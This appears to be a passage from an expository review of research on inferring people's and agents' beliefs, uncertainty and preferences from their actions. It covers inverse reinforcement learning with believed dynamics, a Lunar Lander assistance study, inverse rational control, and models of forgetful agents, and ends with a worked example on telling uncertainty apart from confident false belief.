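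The fuller journal paper, *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015), reports two laboratory experiments in which the model recovered people's beliefs about as accurately as human observers did. Rafferty's doctoral thesis, *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design*, found that feedback based on the inferences helped people learn more efficiently. It also used the approach to diagnose students' misunderstandings of algebra from their worked solutions to equations. Algebra seems a natural place to look for confident error, because a student who has learned a wrong rule for moving terms across an equals sign will often apply it without hesitation.

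These studies give good evidence that an observer who knows the goal can recover what someone believes about her actions. They give much less evidence about her confidence. If the model puts half its probability on "blue means left" and half on "blue is random", the *observer* can't tell which belief the student holds, but each candidate is a belief she holds with certainty. No candidate represents a student who is herself torn between the two, and the belief she reports from the menu might be only her best guess.

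### Estimating wants and beliefs together

All of these researchers knew the goal in advance. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out a more ambitious problem: to estimate the demonstrator's reward, the dynamics that she believes in, and the real dynamics, all from the same demonstrations. They look for the values that make the recorded trajectories most likely. Leaving out the starting state, the probability of one trajectory is

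$$\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The choice probabilities $\pi$ depend on the demonstrator's reward and her believed dynamics, $P_A$, so her choices are evidence about her wants and beliefs combined. What happens after she acts is evidence about the world, because the transition probabilities $P$ depend only on the real dynamics.

Herman and colleagues then tested a simpler case, in which a simulated traveller crossed a grid made from a satellite image. Moves succeeded 80 percent of the time in open country but only 30 percent of the time in forest, so she had to weigh short cuts against reliability. The researchers assumed she knew these odds, which made $P_A$ and $P$ equal.

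This assumption lets the observer learn about places she avoids. If she stays out of the forest, the observer sees few moves there and would normally learn little about it. But if she knows the odds, her avoidance is evidence that the forest is difficult. With this extra information, the method estimated the dynamics more accurately than two existing methods and needed far fewer demonstrations to predict her behaviour well. It also made better predictions when the researchers applied what it had learned to a second map.

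The gain would disappear if her beliefs about the forest were false, because the observer could then learn from her avoidance only what she thought of the forest. Herman and colleagues say later work could exploit the difference between the real dynamics and the expert's estimate of them. Their equations separate the two, but their experiments don't test a demonstrator whose beliefs are wrong.

### Fitting a believed physics to someone's choices

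Reddy and colleagues study a demonstrator whose beliefs are wrong. They first estimate her internal model by watching her perform tasks with known rewards. They then use that model to interpret her actions when they don't know her aims.

They assume that she chooses by the softmax rule with $\sigma = 1$. Her values for task $i$ satisfy the soft Bellman equation, with the dynamics that she believes in, $T_\phi$, in place of the real ones:

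$$Q_i(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T_\phi(s'|s,a)\,\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \beta V_i(s')\big], \qquad V_i(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q_i(s,a)$$

$V_i$ is a smoothed version of the value of her best action. For example, if she has two actions worth 5 and 3, $V_i$ is about 5.13. The parameters $\phi$ describe her beliefs and are the same for every task. Each task has its own rewards, and so its own $Q_i$.

The direct way to find $\phi$ would be to guess a set of beliefs, solve her planning problem, compare the result with her choices, and start again with a better guess. Reddy and colleagues avoid solving the whole problem each time by adjusting her values and her beliefs together. They define the soft Bellman error $\delta_i(s,a)$ as the left side of the equation for $Q_i$ minus the right side. It is zero everywhere when the values are exactly those of a planner who believes $T_\phi$. They then minimise

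$$\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} -\log \pi_i(a|s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \int \sum_a \delta_i(s,a)^2\, ds$$

The logarithms are summed over her choices and are small when the fitted values make those choices likely. The penalty is small when the values follow from her supposed beliefs and the known rewards, and the constant $\rho$ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the values could fit her choices perfectly and we could learn nothing from them about her beliefs.

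In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer thought the penalty method simple but rather inefficient and unstable. Another pointed out that the method turns the planning equation into a second term to minimise, although the paper presents the equation as a constraint. The fitted values can therefore differ somewhat from what any planner with those beliefs would compute.

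The tasks need known rewards because beliefs and rewards both affect $Q_i$. Reddy and colleagues say that their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that in practice learning the right beliefs then usually becomes too hard. For example, suppose the observer knows that the traveller at the bridge values her time at $1 a minute, and she takes the bridge route without phoning. She must have given "open" a probability of at least 0.75, because below that phoning would have been the better plan.

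Even when the rewards are known, an observer who sees only one task can infer an absurd belief. If the player's only task is to reach the top-left corner, the observer can explain everything she does by supposing that she expected each key she pressed to take her straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different targets, because a belief that the up key leads to the top-left corner does not explain why she presses it on her way to the top-right one.

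They also try restricting the beliefs that she could hold. Under their action-intent prior, she may be confused about which action does what, but she expects only results that some real action could produce:

$$T_\phi(s'|s,a) = \sum_{a^{\text{int}}} T^{\text{real}}(s'|s,a^{\text{int}})\, f_\phi(a^{\text{int}}|s,a)$$

Here $f_\phi$ is the probability that a player who performs $a$ intends to perform $a^{\text{int}}$. If she presses "left" because she thinks it moves her down, $f_\phi$ assigns probability 1 to "down". This restriction rules out beliefs like "one key press will carry me across the whole map", even if the player does hold them. Its value therefore depends on how well the observer understands which mistakes people make.

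### Tests on simulated players

Reddy and colleagues first tried the method on a seven-by-seven grid, where any of the 49 squares could be the target. They scrambled one simulated player's understanding of the four direction keys in the same way on every square, while for another player the scrambling could differ from square to square. The method recovered the consistent confusion more easily, and its estimates improved with more tasks. The action-intent prior helped when the confusion was consistent but had mixed effects when it varied.

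They next tested the player who ignores inertia. The method correctly inferred that she thought the dot's speed did not carry over from one step to the next and that each key press changed its position directly.

In another test on the grid, the researchers tried to recover the rewards of a player who had mixed up what the keys did. Ordinary IRL failed when they assumed that she understood the keys. When they first estimated her internal model and then gave it to the same IRL algorithm, they recovered accurate rewards. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage approach.

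One NIPS reviewer called the comparison with ordinary IRL unfair because the two methods make such different assumptions about the player. The comparison with simultaneous estimation partly addresses this objection, though the two-stage method still has the advantage of using observations of her on tasks with known rewards. Another reviewer doubted that such observations would often be available. The observer needs someone who is willing to demonstrate several tasks and whose goals on those tasks are clear, yet who is seriously wrong about how her actions work.

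The simulations show that the method can detect a demonstrator's confident false belief. The researchers gave the demonstrators those beliefs, so the results can't show how common such beliefs are among people.

### Twelve people and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, which gave nine tasks with known rewards. Each player had 9 to 18 practice attempts, then 45 attempts without help and 45 with it. The researchers varied which set came first so that improvement with practice wouldn't distort the comparison.

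Seven settings, including engine power and game speed, govern the game's physics. The researchers drew 100 random combinations and estimated how much weight each should get in the players' internal model. Game speed mattered far more than the other settings, so they held the rest at their true values and searched over speed alone. The speed that best explained how people played was lower than the real one. This fits the researchers' observation that people flew as though gravity were weaker than it was and crashed into the ground.

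The help worked by translating between the two versions of the game. When a player took an action $a^h$, the computer worked out where she would expect the lander to go under the slower physics. It then carried out the action whose real effect came closest:

$$a_t = \arg\min_a D_{\text{KL}}\big(T_\phi(s_{t+1}|s_t,a^h_t)\,\|\,T^{\text{real}}(s_{t+1}|s_t,a)\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. The computer needed only the player's expectation of what her action would do, not the locations of the flags.

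Players landed successfully far more often with help and crashed far less. The researchers tested each difference with an analysis of variance, which compares the average change with how much it varies between players. The results were $F(1,11) = 109.58$ for successes and $F(1,11) = 126.33$ for crashes, both with $p < 0.0001$. With only 12 players, values this large mean the help had a strong and consistent effect.

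The same model seems to have fit every player. The researchers helped each player using a model fitted to earlier players' unassisted play. When they later fitted a model to her own unassisted play, they got the same one. Either the players shared a misconception, or something else about the game made them all fly as if the game were slower.

### Were the players confident?

The study can't answer this directly because its method assumes that the player is confident. For continuous tasks, Reddy and colleagues use a deterministic internal model, in which the player expects exactly one result from each action. This makes the computation easier, but one NIPS reviewer objected that people seem to take uncertainty into account, citing research on how people catch balls. The method also assumes that the player's beliefs stay the same, even if she crashes repeatedly.

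The mixture of 100 physics settings can represent a player who is uncertain, such as one who gives 60 percent to one game speed and 40 percent to another, but not one who acts to reduce her uncertainty. In the fitted equation, she averages over the settings afresh at every step, and the value of a future state does not depend on what she has learned on the way. Like Ruth with her fair coin, she faces a risk but has nothing to find out, so she would never fire an engine briefly just to see how the lander responded. The researchers' final estimate also used a single speed rather than a mixture.

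After playing, participants rated a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral. Their average answers give some idea of how much they trusted their understanding of the game:

| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
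| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

Without help, people were only slightly inclined to say they understood the physics, and they mostly disagreed that the game had carried out their intended actions. They seem to have noticed that the lander wasn't doing what they expected, which is hard to reconcile with a belief held at a probability near one. But they didn't think they had improved, which somewhat supports the assumption that their internal model stayed the same.

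Both could be true, because a person may realise that her sense of the controls is wrong without knowing how to correct it, and so keep playing as before. Her actions would then look confident even though she would say, if asked, that she was struggling. The ratings are averages from 12 people looking back on the game, so they aren't conclusive, but they are evidence against the simplest version of the view.

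Slow reactions could also explain the result. A NIPS reviewer asked of the grid experiments whether a player might know the controls well but fail to choose the right key in time. The concern is stronger for Lunar Lander, which is fast and awkward to control. Someone who fully understood the physics but reacted late would also crash, and her play would also look better suited to a slower game. Players changed actions 18 times a minute without help and 84 times with it, while the lander's average speed fell by 30 percent. These changes are roughly what one would expect if the players had been struggling to keep up without help.

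The success of the help does not rule this out. A slower, steadier lander is probably easier to fly whatever the pilot believes, and the study had no comparison in which the computer slowed the lander down regardless of the pilot's beliefs. The study also did not try to infer what the players wanted, so the evidence that the method improves inferred rewards comes entirely from simulated players. One reviewer suggested adding a test with a different objective, such as hovering.

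Reddy and colleagues themselves raise another possibility, that people might understand the real dynamics but use a simpler model because the real ones are too hard to plan with. A doctor on a busy night may treat every older patient with chest pain as having a heart attack, even though he knows that many of them are not. While he follows this rule, he behaves like a doctor who believes that they all are. The difficulty of planning supports the view that people knowingly use a false model at least as well as it supports the view that they sincerely believe one.

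### Later methods

Later researchers have returned to estimating rewards and beliefs together. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this for problems with many variables. The algorithm can account for an expert's action by raising the reward or by changing the believed dynamics so that the action leads to a better outcome. The paper adds a prior to restrain both changes, since otherwise a truly high reward looks the same as "falsely optimistic dynamics".

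*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a system to infer rewards from examples of flawed behaviour, so the observer need not decide in advance whether the demonstrator was unsure or mistaken. Existing methods each allow for a particular fault, such as false beliefs or short-sightedness, and the paper cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and Abate that assuming the wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to the wrong reward. However, the paper's guarantee for unknown kinds of error requires training examples from demonstrators who behave the same way as the person whose preferences the observer wants to know.

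## The view that people are unsure within a model that is itself wrong

The traveller at the bridge could be unsure about one thing and mistaken about another. Suppose she gives "open" a probability of 0.7, as before, but her map is out of date and she is certain that the long route takes 30 minutes instead of 40. If she phones, she expects to travel for $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 30 = 16$ minutes. The bridge route without a call would take 25 minutes on average. She therefore expects the $5 call to save her nine minutes, so if she makes it, she must value her time at about $33 an hour or more. An observer who assumed that she knew the real travel times would put that minimum at $50.

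Her call shows that she plans around her doubts about the bridge. But she wouldn't call about the long route, because she doesn't know there is anything to ask. Several research groups have modelled demonstrators like her, who plan carefully around their uncertainty using a model that is partly wrong.

### One prior for doubt and error

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a demonstrator by what she likes, what she believes before she sets out, how noisy her choices are, and how strongly she prefers immediate rewards. As in the food-truck study, the observer uses Bayes' rule to find the combinations of these traits that best explain her actions.

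Her beliefs are a single prior over states. Like the traveller's probability that the bridge is open, this prior can represent either doubt or confident error, so the observer doesn't have to decide in advance which she has.

In one example, a person looking for lunch can choose between a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. She walks the long way round, past the noodle shop, and eats at the café. The noodle shop is closed, but the observer doesn't know whether she knew that. She may have wanted noodles and found the shop shut. She may have avoided the shorter route because it passes a doughnut shop and she knew she would give in. Or she may have chosen the route at random.

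Suppose the café is worth 3 to her, noodles are worth $N$, and taking the long way round subtracts 1. If she thinks the shop is open with probability $p$, walking past it makes sense when $p(N-3) > 1$. So if she walks past it, she must value noodles at more than 4.1 when $p = 0.9$, more than 5 when $p = 0.5$, and more than 13 when $p = 0.1$. The less likely she thought the shop was to be open, the more she must have wanted noodles.

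Evans and colleagues cap how much the demonstrator can like anything, which limits this trade-off. If the cap were 10, no liking for noodles could explain her walk at $p = 0.1$, and the observer would have to explain it by the doughnuts or by noise, which work equally well however much she likes noodles. The joint posterior follows this pattern. Her route is most plausible under a strong belief that the shop was open if she also liked noodles a lot, but if she didn't believe it was open, her liking for noodles makes no difference. So the observer learns about her taste for noodles only to the extent that she may have thought she could get some.

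Evans and colleagues also showed the route to 40 people and asked them to explain it. One wrote that the man had headed for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. The three most likely kinds of explanation were the same in the model and among the participants, with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above avoiding temptation in both.

To compare the two, the researchers counted a belief as false if the demonstrator gave "open" a probability above 0.85. This is a sensible way to turn "he thought it was open" into a number, but someone at 0.86 still sees a 14 percent chance of being wrong and would check if checking were easy enough. By the definitions used here, she has acknowledged uncertainty. The study therefore shows that one model can cover both conditions, but it doesn't test whether an observer can tell them apart.

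The model also allows the demonstrator to be wrong about herself. She may take the shorter way to the café without foreseeing that she will stop for doughnuts. But she can be wrong about the world only by mistaking its state, such as which shops are open. She knows how walking works and that she will see whether a shop is open when she arrives.

### Solving the wrong problem well

*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) also allows errors about the dynamics and the observations. The agent faces a POMDP but has the wrong parameters for it, and it plans optimally for the POMDP it thinks it faces. The observer has to infer the parameters the agent assumes along with its rewards.

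In their example, an animal forages at two boxes. Food appears in each box and disappears from it at random, and the box's colour is an unreliable hint about whether it contains food. The animal can walk between the boxes, rest in the middle, or press a button to open a box and get any food inside. Getting food adds 1 to the animal's reward, pressing the button subtracts 0.3, and each step between locations subtracts 0.2.

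In the simulation, food appeared in the first box with probability 0.15 per step if the box was empty, and disappeared with probability 0.05 per step if it was full. The simulated forager was certain that these probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose it has just emptied the box, so it knows there is no food there. Five steps later, ignoring the colours, it puts the probability of food at 0.55, when the correct figure is 0.50. The forager is unsure whether there is food in the box, and its false beliefs about the rates affect how unsure it is.

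Wu and colleagues collect everything they want to know about the forager in a list of parameters, $\theta$. It includes the rates the forager believes in, how informative it thinks the colours are, and what it likes and dislikes. For each candidate $\theta$, its belief follows from Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto O_\theta(o_{t+1}|s',a_t) \sum_s T_\theta(s'|s,a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

Here $T_\theta$ gives the transition probabilities the forager believes are correct, and $O_\theta$ gives the probability it assigns to each observation. The observer uses the same softmax rule as before to calculate how likely a planner with this $\theta$ would be to act as the forager did.

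A change in $\theta$ can therefore affect the predictions in two ways. A higher believed rate of food changes both what the forager believes at each moment and the best action given that belief, whereas a higher button cost changes only the best action. If the observer knows what the forager saw and did, this calculation doesn't use the real rates. Choi and Kim, by contrast, use the same probabilities for the world and for the expert's reasoning about it.

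The researchers divide the forager's possible beliefs into a limited number of levels, since an animal probably can't distinguish between 70 and 80 percent confidence. They also let its belief drift randomly between neighbouring levels, so the observer can estimate only how probable each belief is. The algorithm starts with a guess at $\theta$ and works out which beliefs the forager probably held at each step. It then adjusts $\theta$ to make those beliefs and the observed actions more likely, and repeats the two stages until the estimates converge.

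After 5,000 steps of behaviour, the estimates were close to the forager's true parameters, and the inferred beliefs correlated strongly with its real ones. The small remaining errors had opposing effects. The fitted forager believed that food appeared more often and lasted longer than the real forager did, which would lead it to open the boxes more often, but it also had a higher cost for pressing the button, which would lead it to open them less often. A second forager simulated with the fitted parameters divided its time and actions in much the same way as the first. Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to limited data and expect more data to reduce them.

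The method can in principle also detect errors about how the world is organised. An animal may assume that food appears at a changing rate when the rate is fixed, or that two boxes tend to fill together when they are independent. The observer can test for such a belief by including it among the candidates, but can't discover one that was left out.

### Catching fireflies

Solving a new planning problem for every guess at $\theta$ becomes very slow when positions and movements are continuous. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, avoid this by first training neural networks that take $\theta$ as one of their inputs and act well for any $\theta$ in a given range. The observer can then try different values without planning again. Pitkow told Cashin-Garbutt (2021), in *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*,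 that the researchers give the animal's task to a family of artificial agents, each with the best policy for a different world, and see which one behaves most like the animal.

The task is to catch a "firefly", a target that appears briefly in a virtual world and then vanishes. The agent has to travel to where the target was and stop, and it gets a reward if it stops close enough.

In the simplest version, the agent moves along a line and gets no information on the way. It can go left, go right or stop. Its belief about its position relative to the target is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, which change with each action $a$:

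$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + g\,a, \qquad \sigma^2_{t+1} = \sigma^2_t + \sigma_0^2$$

The gain $g$ is how far the agent thinks one step takes it, and $\sigma_0$ is how much random error it thinks each step adds. The two parameters affect the agent's behaviour differently.

Suppose each step moves the agent 1 unit, but the agent is certain that each step moves it 1.25 units. The firefly is 10 units away. After eight steps the agent thinks it has arrived, so it stops, 2 units short. It will stop short every time, covering 80 percent of the distance to any target.

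Suppose, for illustration, that the agent gets a reward of 1 for stopping within 1 unit of the firefly, which counts as a catch, and a penalty of 0.08 for each step. If the agent thinks $\sigma_0$ is 0.3, its uncertainty after eight steps has a standard deviation of 0.85. It expects to catch the firefly 76 percent of the time, so its expected reward of 0.76 exceeds the 0.64 penalty for the steps. If it thinks $\sigma_0$ is 0.5, the standard deviation is 1.41 and the expected success rate falls to 52 percent, so it expects to do better by staying where it is. It would still go after a firefly 5 units away, because it would expect to catch that one 68 percent of the time for a penalty of 0.32.

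So an observer can infer the agent's false belief about the gain mainly from where it stops, and its acknowledged uncertainty from which fireflies it thinks are worth pursuing. These signals don't separate the two perfectly, because the agent could also be wrong about how noisy its steps are, like the driver who misjudges how often her brakes fail.

Unknown rewards complicate this further. An agent that thinks $\sigma_0$ is 0.3 but has a penalty of 0.1 per step would also pursue the firefly at 5 units and ignore the one at 10. An observer who saw only those two choices couldn't tell whether the agent doubted its aim or disliked effort.

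Daptardar and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests, where the unknowns were gains and noise. In the one-dimensional version, the true values nearly always fell within the method's 95 percent confidence intervals. They then tested a two-dimensional version in which the agent could also turn and received noisy observations of its own movement. The method recovered the noise and two gains, one for moving forward and one for turning, and its estimates of the agent's changing beliefs closely matched the real ones.

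These agents were all simulated, and they never doubted the gain itself, so they had no reason to take a trial step to see how far it carried them. Daptardar and colleagues suggest an extension in which the agent treats such parameters as hidden variables that change slowly, and updates its beliefs about them. That would make the agent much like the Bayes-adaptive planner that tests its brakes on ice. The observer would then have to infer what the agent believed about how the parameters change.

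### People who walk too far

Real people make a consistent error in tasks like this one. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Observer Model Reveals Origins of Bias in Visual Path Integration*, asked people to travel to a goal in virtual reality, judging distance only from the movement of the scene. Participants generally went past the goal. The agent with a believed gain of 1.25 stops short, so they behaved more like an agent that thinks its steps are shorter than they are. An agent with a believed gain of 0.8, for example, would take 12.5 steps to cover what it thought was 10 units.

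The researchers compared two explanations. People might judge their speed correctly but gradually lose track of the distance they had covered, or they might expect to be moving slowly and so underestimate their speed. The second explanation fitted the data better.

An expectation of slow speeds is a false belief in this setting, but its effect depends on how uncertain the person is about what she sees. In a simple version, her prior over speeds is a bell curve centred on zero, with four times the variance of the noise in what she sees. By Bayes' rule, she estimates her speed at 80 percent of what she observes, so she overshoots a target at 10 units by 2.5 units. If the noise had a tenth of that variance, her prior would be just as wrong, but she would rely on it much less. Her estimate would be about 98 percent of the observed speed, and she would hardly overshoot.

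Over long distances, the error reversed, and people stopped short of the target. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had predicted this from a model in which people maximise their expected reward while becoming less sure of their position. If uncertainty grows in proportion to the distance covered, a person improves her chances by stopping a little early, before her position becomes even less certain. For a nearby target this effect is small, and the slow-speed prior has more influence.

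This is the best evidence here that people are unsure and mistaken at the same time. A fixed false belief about speed would not by itself explain the reversal, and uncertainty alone would not explain why people overshoot nearby targets. But the experimenters told people where to go, so the study only shows how beliefs affect movement when the observer already knows the goal.

*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) used *Inverse rational control* to infer both an internal model and a reward function. Pitkow says that he and his colleagues demonstrated the approach on an artificial neural network they had trained on a foraging task. This is a harder test than a simulated planner, because the network learned its behaviour and nobody gave it explicit beliefs to recover. It is still an easier test than one on animals, whose wants the researchers don't control.

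### Needing the light or liking it

Someone who goes out of her way to learn something can look as if she enjoys the detour. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, studied this confusion in a simulated room with a light at one side. An agent has to reach a target in the dark part of the room. Its reading $y$ of its own position $x$ gets worse with horizontal distance from the light, which is at position 5:

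$$y = x + \sigma\,|x_1 - 5|\,w$$

Here $w$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If $\sigma$ is 0.2, the typical error is 0.2 when the agent is one unit from the light and 2 when it is ten units away. A sensible agent therefore goes to the light first to find out its own position, then heads for the target.

But an agent that likes the light might take the same route. Straub and colleagues represent this preference with a cost of $c(x_1-5)^2$ at each step, so a positive $c$ means the agent dislikes being away from the light. The observer has to decide how much of the detour to attribute to the agent's uncertainty, measured by $\sigma$, and how much to its preferences, which include $c$.

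The observer sees only the agent's path and has to work out what the agent saw and believed along the way. For any candidate $\sigma$ and $c$, the method keeps a probability distribution over the agent's belief. At each step it predicts where the agent will go next, scores that prediction against the agent's move, and then uses the move to revise the distribution. Unlike an extension of inverse rational control that Kwon and colleagues published in 2020, the method doesn't require the observer to know the agent's control signals, such as the commands its muscles receive.

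The researchers simulated 100 journeys by an agent with $\sigma = 0.2$ and no liking for the light. Their method recovered values close to both. A standard method that didn't model what the agent could see found the right target, but wrongly inferred that the agent liked being in the lit part of the room. This is the same mistake as deciding that the traveller at the bridge likes making phone calls.

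The method also did better on four other tasks, in which the unknowns were the costs of effort and of speed at the end and the noise in the agent's movements and senses. The errors below are medians, relative to the true value, so 0.11 means that a typical estimate was off by 11 percent:

| Task | Method that models the agent's beliefs | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
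| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

The reaching and walking tasks come from research on human movement, but Straub and colleagues used simulated agents for all of them, and those agents had an accurate idea of how noisy their own senses were. The results are therefore good evidence that an observer can separate uncertainty from preference when the demonstrator is uncertain but correct about how noisy her senses are, and weaker evidence about a demonstrator who thinks she sees better or worse than she does.

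Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025), in *Computational elements of natural vision*, review a related experiment in which people watched two places on a screen for brief events and learned how long the events tended to last at each. Their performance got slightly worse over time in the easier conditions, which seems odd given that they were learning. A model that combines their uncertainty about how much time had passed with a small penalty for moving their eyes accounts for this. People behaved as if they would accept about a 1.55 percentage point lower chance of detecting an event to avoid one shift of gaze. The penalty explains why they stopped looking as often when the events were easy to catch.

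Rothkopf and Hayhoe also describe a first application of these inverse methods to people who responded continuously to a changing stimulus. It recovered each person's perceptual uncertainty, movement noise and internal costs, as well as their false beliefs about the experiment. This comes closest to what an observer of ordinary behaviour would need. But Rothkopf and Hayhoe say that nobody has yet applied the methods to longer, natural tasks, and that whether the methods will scale is an open question.

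### A planner that forgets

The agents in inverse rational control remember everything they have seen. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) instead give the agent a correct model of the world but an unreliable memory. A person looking for her phone may search several rooms because she has forgotten where she last used it, even though she understands how phones and rooms work.

Their agent applies Bayes' rule to whatever it now remembers, as if its memory were accurate. If an old observation changes or drops out of its memory, its belief changes too, even though it has observed nothing new. But the researchers train the agent's policy with this forgetting in place, so it learns behavior that works well for a forgetful agent.

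This agent doesn't fit neatly into either category. At any moment it may hold a false belief and not doubt the memory behind it, yet its habits allow for its forgetfulness. Similarly, a person might always photograph where she parked, even if on any given morning she doesn't think she will forget.

Zhu and colleagues tested the agent in a T-shaped maze. The agent starts in a corridor and can go down into a room to see an object, such as a ball. It then has to go to the arm of the T that contains the same object. It sees only the squares around it, and it earns more if it arrives sooner. At each step, it forgets each sighting of the object with probability $\theta$.

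- With perfect memory, the agent takes one step down, sees the object, and goes straight to the correct arm.
- At 40 percent memory loss, it stays to collect more observations of the object before it leaves.
- At 70 percent, it sets off, appears to forget what it saw, and goes back to check.
- At 100 percent, it doesn't look at all and simply guesses.

The rate of forgetting helps explain this. If the agent loses each sighting with probability $\theta$ in every round, a sighting survives $n$ rounds with probability $(1-\theta)^n$. When $\theta$ is 40 percent, one sighting has a 22 percent chance of surviving three rounds. If the agent stays to see the object twice more, so that its sightings have faced three, four and five rounds, the chance that at least one survives is 37 percent. When $\theta$ is 70 percent, a single sighting has less than a 3 percent chance of surviving three rounds,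 so an agent that has left the room will often have to return. When $\theta$ is 100 percent, looking takes time and achieves nothing because no sighting survives even one round.

An observer who assumed perfect memory would have trouble with all but the first of these. The agent that goes back to the room might seem to like it, and the one that guesses might seem not to care which arm it reaches.

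Zhu and colleagues infer the rate of forgetting with a nested particle filter, because the number of possible remembered histories grows so quickly with each step that exact inference is impractical. The observer starts with many guesses at $\theta$, each paired with a set of guesses about what the agent currently remembers. After each action, the observer updates the remembered histories, applying forgetting to each at its assumed rate. It then works out the belief that each history implies and looks up how likely an agent with that belief and that $\theta$ would be to take the observed action. Guesses that made the action likely gain weight.

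In simulations with true values from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1, the average error in the estimate fell by 90 percent within 45 steps and by 95 percent within 78. After 100 steps it was about 0.009. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the observer was unsure for a while whether the value was 0.4 or 0.6, because agents with those rates often act the same way.

The observer already knew the maze, what the agent wanted, what the agent had seen, and how the agent's memory failed in general. It also used the same trained policies that had produced the agent's behaviour. It had to infer only a single number and the beliefs that followed from it, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an observer could also infer the agent's preferences.

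Zhu and colleagues do show why the number is useful. They trained a simulated assistant that could remind the agent of what it had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell it what to do. The assistant rarely intervened when agents had good memories. It gave moderately forgetful agents more reminders and suggestions, and relied on direct instructions for agents that would have forgotten a reminder immediately.

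### More to identify

These models are more realistic than models that allow only doubt or only error, but the observer has more to infer. The model of the forager at the two boxes has ten parameters: four believed rates for the food, two believed settings for the colours, two costs, a value for resting and a noise level. If the observer could assume that the forager understood the task, the first six would be known from the design of the experiment. Otherwise the observer has to estimate all ten from the same behaviour.

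Daptardar and colleagues call inferring both rewards and dynamics "in general, an ill-posed problem", but one that becomes solvable if the model is restricted enough. Straub and colleagues warn that ambiguous solutions become more of a concern as the number of parameters grows. Whether more data would resolve the ambiguity depends on identification, which varies by problem.

The extra freedom also makes a good fit less impressive. Inverse rational control looks for the beliefs and rewards that make an animal's behaviour closest to optimal, so the best fit always describes a rational animal. Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that, with real data, the best fit doesn't show that the animal belongs to the family of agents they considered.

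Recent studies of animals have looked for simpler descriptions. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* (Nicoletti and Celani, 2026) reconstructs how rats and mice turn what they sense into actions, without assuming any knowledge of their environment or internal mechanisms. *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) infers the changing rewards of mice as they catch crickets or learn a maze, and tests its models by predicting actions left out of the fitting. That test would expose a model that predicts behaviour badly, but it would probably have missed the errors in the fitted forager, which overestimated the food and the cost of pressing the button and still behaved much like the real one.

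## When the same choices fit both explanations

More data would probably correct the errors in the fitted forager. Other confusions would remain with any amount of data, because two demonstrators with different beliefs can make the same choices every time they are observed. The problem of identification, as economists call it, is whether the available data could ever determine which beliefs and rewards produced the behaviour.

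### One trip looks the same

Ines and Karl both need to cross the traveller's river. Ines has heard that the bridge may be shut all season, and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it is open. Karl is sure that the bridge has a 60 percent chance of being open each day, regardless of whether it was open on other days. In fact, the bridge is either open all season or shut all season. Ines is unsure which, and Karl has a confident false belief about how the bridge works.

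Suppose for now that neither can phone ahead. Both expect the bridge route to take $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 60 = 30$ minutes. The long route takes 40, so both take the bridge.

Changing the numbers wouldn't separate them. Suppose a demonstrator gives probability $b(\theta)$ to each of several models of the dynamics, and $u(s')$ is her reward for ending up in state $s'$. The reward she expects from action $a$ is

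$$\sum_\theta b(\theta) \sum_{s'} T_\theta(s'|s,a)\,u(s') \;=\; \sum_{s'} \Big[\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,T_\theta(s'|s,a)\Big] u(s')$$

The two sides add up the same terms in a different order. The left side describes someone who is unsure which model is right, and the right side describes someone who is certain of the average of those models, shown in square brackets. Both people give every action the same value, so they make the same choice, or the same mixture of choices under the softmax rule. This holds for any $u$, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by designing a cleverer one-off choice.

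This match between Ines's and Karl's choices depends on Ines averaging over the models she thinks possible. If she judged each route by the worst of those models, she would compare 60 minutes by the bridge with 40 by the long route and take the long route. Karl has only one model, so he would still take the bridge.

### The trip after a closure

Ines and Karl come apart when they travel again:

| | Ines's forecast | Ines's route | Karl's forecast | Karl's route |
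|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip | 60% open | Bridge | 60% open | Bridge |
| After finding it open | 100% open | Bridge | 60% open | Bridge |
| After finding it closed | 0% open | Long route | 60% open | Bridge |

Ines learns all she needs to know from a single closure, but Karl learns nothing from it, so he goes back to the bridge and loses another hour.

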